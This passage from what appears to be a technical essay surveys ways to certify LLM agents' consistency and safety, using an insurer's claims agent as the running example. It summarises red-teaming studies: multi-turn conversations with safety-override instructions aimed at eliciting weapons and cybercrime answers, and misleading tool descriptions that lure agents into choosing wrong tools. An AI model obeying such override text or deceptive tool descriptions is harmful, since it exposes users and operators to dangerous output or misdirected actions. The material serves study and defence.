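Pr(D ≥ δ) ≤ U / δ

For example, if U is 0.5, the total reaches 2 with probability at most 25%. Abichandani and colleagues apply the measure to two runs from the same situation, but the equation also applies to a run on a claim and a run on its rewording. The insurer would then compare U for those two runs with U for two runs on the original claim.

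In practice, a trained neural network estimates U, so the result isn't a certificate. The measure also compares actions position by position, so swapping two lookups counts as disagreement. It is still useful in training, where using it as a reward reduced the variation in task progress between runs in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark.

### Rewording multi-step problems

In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (March 2026) tested whether rewording a problem affects multi-step reasoning. They gave seven models 19 science and mathematics problems in eight versions: unchanged, paraphrased, expanded, shortened, with the facts reordered, in an academic setting, in a business setting, and with a contrasting scenario added. A response counted as invariant if its similarity to a reference solution changed by less than 0.05. The table shows the share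 of invariant responses for the three model families tested in two sizes.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 79.6% (30 billion parameters) | 69.7% (235 billion) |
| Hermes 4 | 50.7% (70 billion) | 67.1% (405 billion) |
| gpt-oss | 27.0% (20 billion) | 64.5% (120 billion) |

The seventh model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 67.1%. By this measure, the larger model was more stable in two of the three families, and stability did not consistently rise or fall with size. De Zarzà and colleagues nevertheless conclude that larger models are more fragile.

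The study is weak evidence about agents because the models had no tools. Each model also produced only one response per version, at temperature 0.7, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rewording from random variation. The similarity score comes from embeddings, which may barely change when the final number does. The most stable model's solutions were less similar to the reference solutions than those of either Hermes model. The contrasting scenario lowered every model's average score, but de Zarzà and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly preserve the meaning.

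### Certificates for conversations and tool choices

One way to certify a long conversation is to find a lower bound p on the probability of success at each turn and multiply these bounds. The bound after k turns is pᵏ, which shrinks as quickly as (1 − ε)ᵀ. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) proposes a tighter bound by dividing conversations into a few typical modes. Sampling whole conversations avoids the multiplication, because each conversation counts as one success or failure, whatever its length.

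Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, take the sampling approach to bound the probability of dangerous answers. They used 68 scenarios, 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime, and wrote 100 related questions for each. A graph connects questions that are similar but not nearly identical. The method draws conversations from it in four ways:

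- It picks questions at random, sometimes with an added instruction for overriding safety training.
- It follows a path through the graph.
- It follows a path that ends close to the harmful request.
- It chooses the next question according to whether the model refused the last one.

Each certificate uses 50 conversations, GPT-4o as the judge and a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval. For cybercrime and random questions, the median interval was 0.72–0.94 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.03–0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4. When the path ended close to the harmful request, Claude's interval rose to 0.20–0.47 and DeepSeek-R1's fell to 0.54–0.81, so the ranking of attacks depends on the model.

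These certificates concern single conversations. For a relational version, the insurer could draw a series of messages, send it once under each name, and have an oracle compare the two conversations. If a simulated claimant reacts to the agent's replies, the messages in the two conversations will soon differ. The insurer then has to use the same rule for choosing messages in both, and the certificate covers the agent and the simulated claimant together.

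*Quantifying Distributional Robustness of Agentic Tool-Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) certifies an agent's choice of tools. A search program first picks a short list of tools from a large collection, and the model chooses from it by reading their descriptions. An attacker adds tools with misleading descriptions and revises them after each choice, for up to ten rounds. A trial succeeds only if the agent chooses a suitable tool in every round.

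They tested four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, using 1,000 trials. Without added tools, the lower bounds on the success rate were between 0.69 and 0.75. After ten rounds of the two most effective attacks, the upper bounds were about 0.20. The agent has more chances to fail in ten rounds than in one, but for Llama-3.1-8B the upper bound was already 0.50 or 0.55 after one round. Guaranteeing that a suitable tool was on the list raised the ten-round upper bound for one of these attacks to only 0.43. In one example, the agent chose a tool called "TimeBridge Pro [official]" over a real booking tool in nine of ten rounds.

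An upper bound of 0.20 on the success rate certifies that tool selection usually fails under this attack. It also refutes the relational guarantee that adding unsuitable tools never changes a suitable choice, since under that guarantee the success rate would not fall. The models are small and the attacker adapts to them, so the figures don't describe ordinary use. For an insurer, the simplest precaution is to give the claims agent a fixed list of tools that outsiders can't extend.

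### Controllers with a model of their surroundings

A neural network that steers a machine also acts in a loop, but the machine follows physical laws that engineers can write down. They call the machine and its surroundings the plant. If x is the state of the plant and N the network, each step has the form

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, N(xₜ))

Reachability analysis computes which states the machine can reach. It starts with a set of possible states, uses bound propagation to enclose the network's outputs, applies f to get a set that contains all possible next states, and repeats. If none of the sets computed over k steps contains a dangerous state, the machine is safe for those k steps.

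Take a balancing robot whose tilt x grows by 10% per step unless its motor corrects it:

xₜ₊₁ = 1.1xₜ + N(xₜ)

Suppose N(x) = −0.6x and the tilt starts between −1 and 1 degree. The next tilt is 1.1x − 0.6x = 0.5x, so it lies between −0.5 and 0.5 degrees. If a prover bounds the two terms separately, it gets 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7 degrees in either direction, and its computed range grows at every step. A useful prover therefore has to track how the motor's action depends on the tilt, just as provers for recurrent networks track dependencies between hidden units.

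To compare two runs, we follow the difference between their tilts. Suppose a prover shows that the slope of N lies between −0.6 and −0.2 for tilts up to 5 degrees. Each step then multiplies the difference by a factor between 0.5 and 0.9, so the network and the machine together are also contracting. After 20 steps, a difference of 1 degree shrinks to at most about 0.12 degrees.

Outside that range the motor may already be at full power, so its output no longer changes with the tilt. The difference then grows by 10% per step, and a difference of 1 degree becomes 6.7 degrees after 20 steps. The proof therefore needs reachability analysis to show that the tilt stays within 5 degrees, and the slope to show that the difference shrinks.

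The guarantee depends on how accurately f models the real machine. Engineers can allow for errors in f by enlarging each set by the largest deviation they expect. Nobody can write such an f for a web browser or an office, because the state would include the code and data of websites, which their owners can change at any time, and the minds of the people who answer the agent's messages. There is also no useful notion of a small difference, because changing one character in a web address can lead to an unrelated page. A model that allowed every possible response would be sound, but the prover would then have to cover every text the agent might read.

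A simulated office with a fixed database and a few tools is much easier to model, but the simulation can be wrong. The medical benchmark in Bellibatlu and colleagues' experiment reported success for any order in a readable format, without carrying it out. Some orders went to an address where the real record server would have rejected them. A proof about that simulation would cover what the agent does after receiving a confirmation, but the real server would return an error message, after which the agent might act differently.

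### Limiting what the agent can read

Many agent systems check each action before carrying it out. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves that some violations of an agent's policy can be detected only by comparing runs. A better option is to keep protected information away from the component that chooses the actions.

Suppose a program replaces the claimant's name with a claim number before the model reads anything, and does the same to every tool result. For two claims that differ only in the name, the proof takes two steps:

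1. Both runs start with the same text, so the first action has the same distribution.
2. If the texts are the same up to some step, so is the distribution of the next action. The filtered tool result doesn't depend on the name, so it also has the same distribution.

The difference per step is therefore ε = 0. Since (1 − 0)ᵀ = 1 for any number of steps T, the guarantee doesn't weaken over time, and it holds for any model.

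The filter has to cover everything the model reads. If a tool sorts its results by surname, their order reveals something about the name. The filter may miss the name if a scanned police report misspells it. If the agent can search the web or the insurer's email for the claim number, it may find the name there.

Hiding a field limits the agent more when the agent needs that field often. The agent can write a letter without the name, because a separate program can insert it into a template. But an agent that can't read names can't notice that the claimant isn't the policyholder, or that the police report names a different victim. The insurer can have a separate program answer fixed questions, such as "Does the name on the claim match the policy?" The agent's choices may then depend on the answer, and the guarantee holds only between names for which the answer is the same. Each further question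 weakens the guarantee, since ten yes-or-no answers can sort names into as many as 1,024 groups.

Filtering free text removes more useful information. To be safe, the insurer might withhold whole documents that could contain the name, and the agent would then lose the other facts in them. Blocking actions after the agent has read something it shouldn't use is also too restrictive. Pandey and colleagues note that a rule that stops every disclosure from that point on also stops runs that comply with the policy.

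The insurer can also divide the work into two stages. In the first, the agent decides the claim and sets the payment without reading the name. In the second, another component receives the name and the decision and handles the correspondence, but can't change the decision. This component can address the claimant properly and answer personal questions. The guarantee then covers the decision and the payment, but not the tone of the letters.
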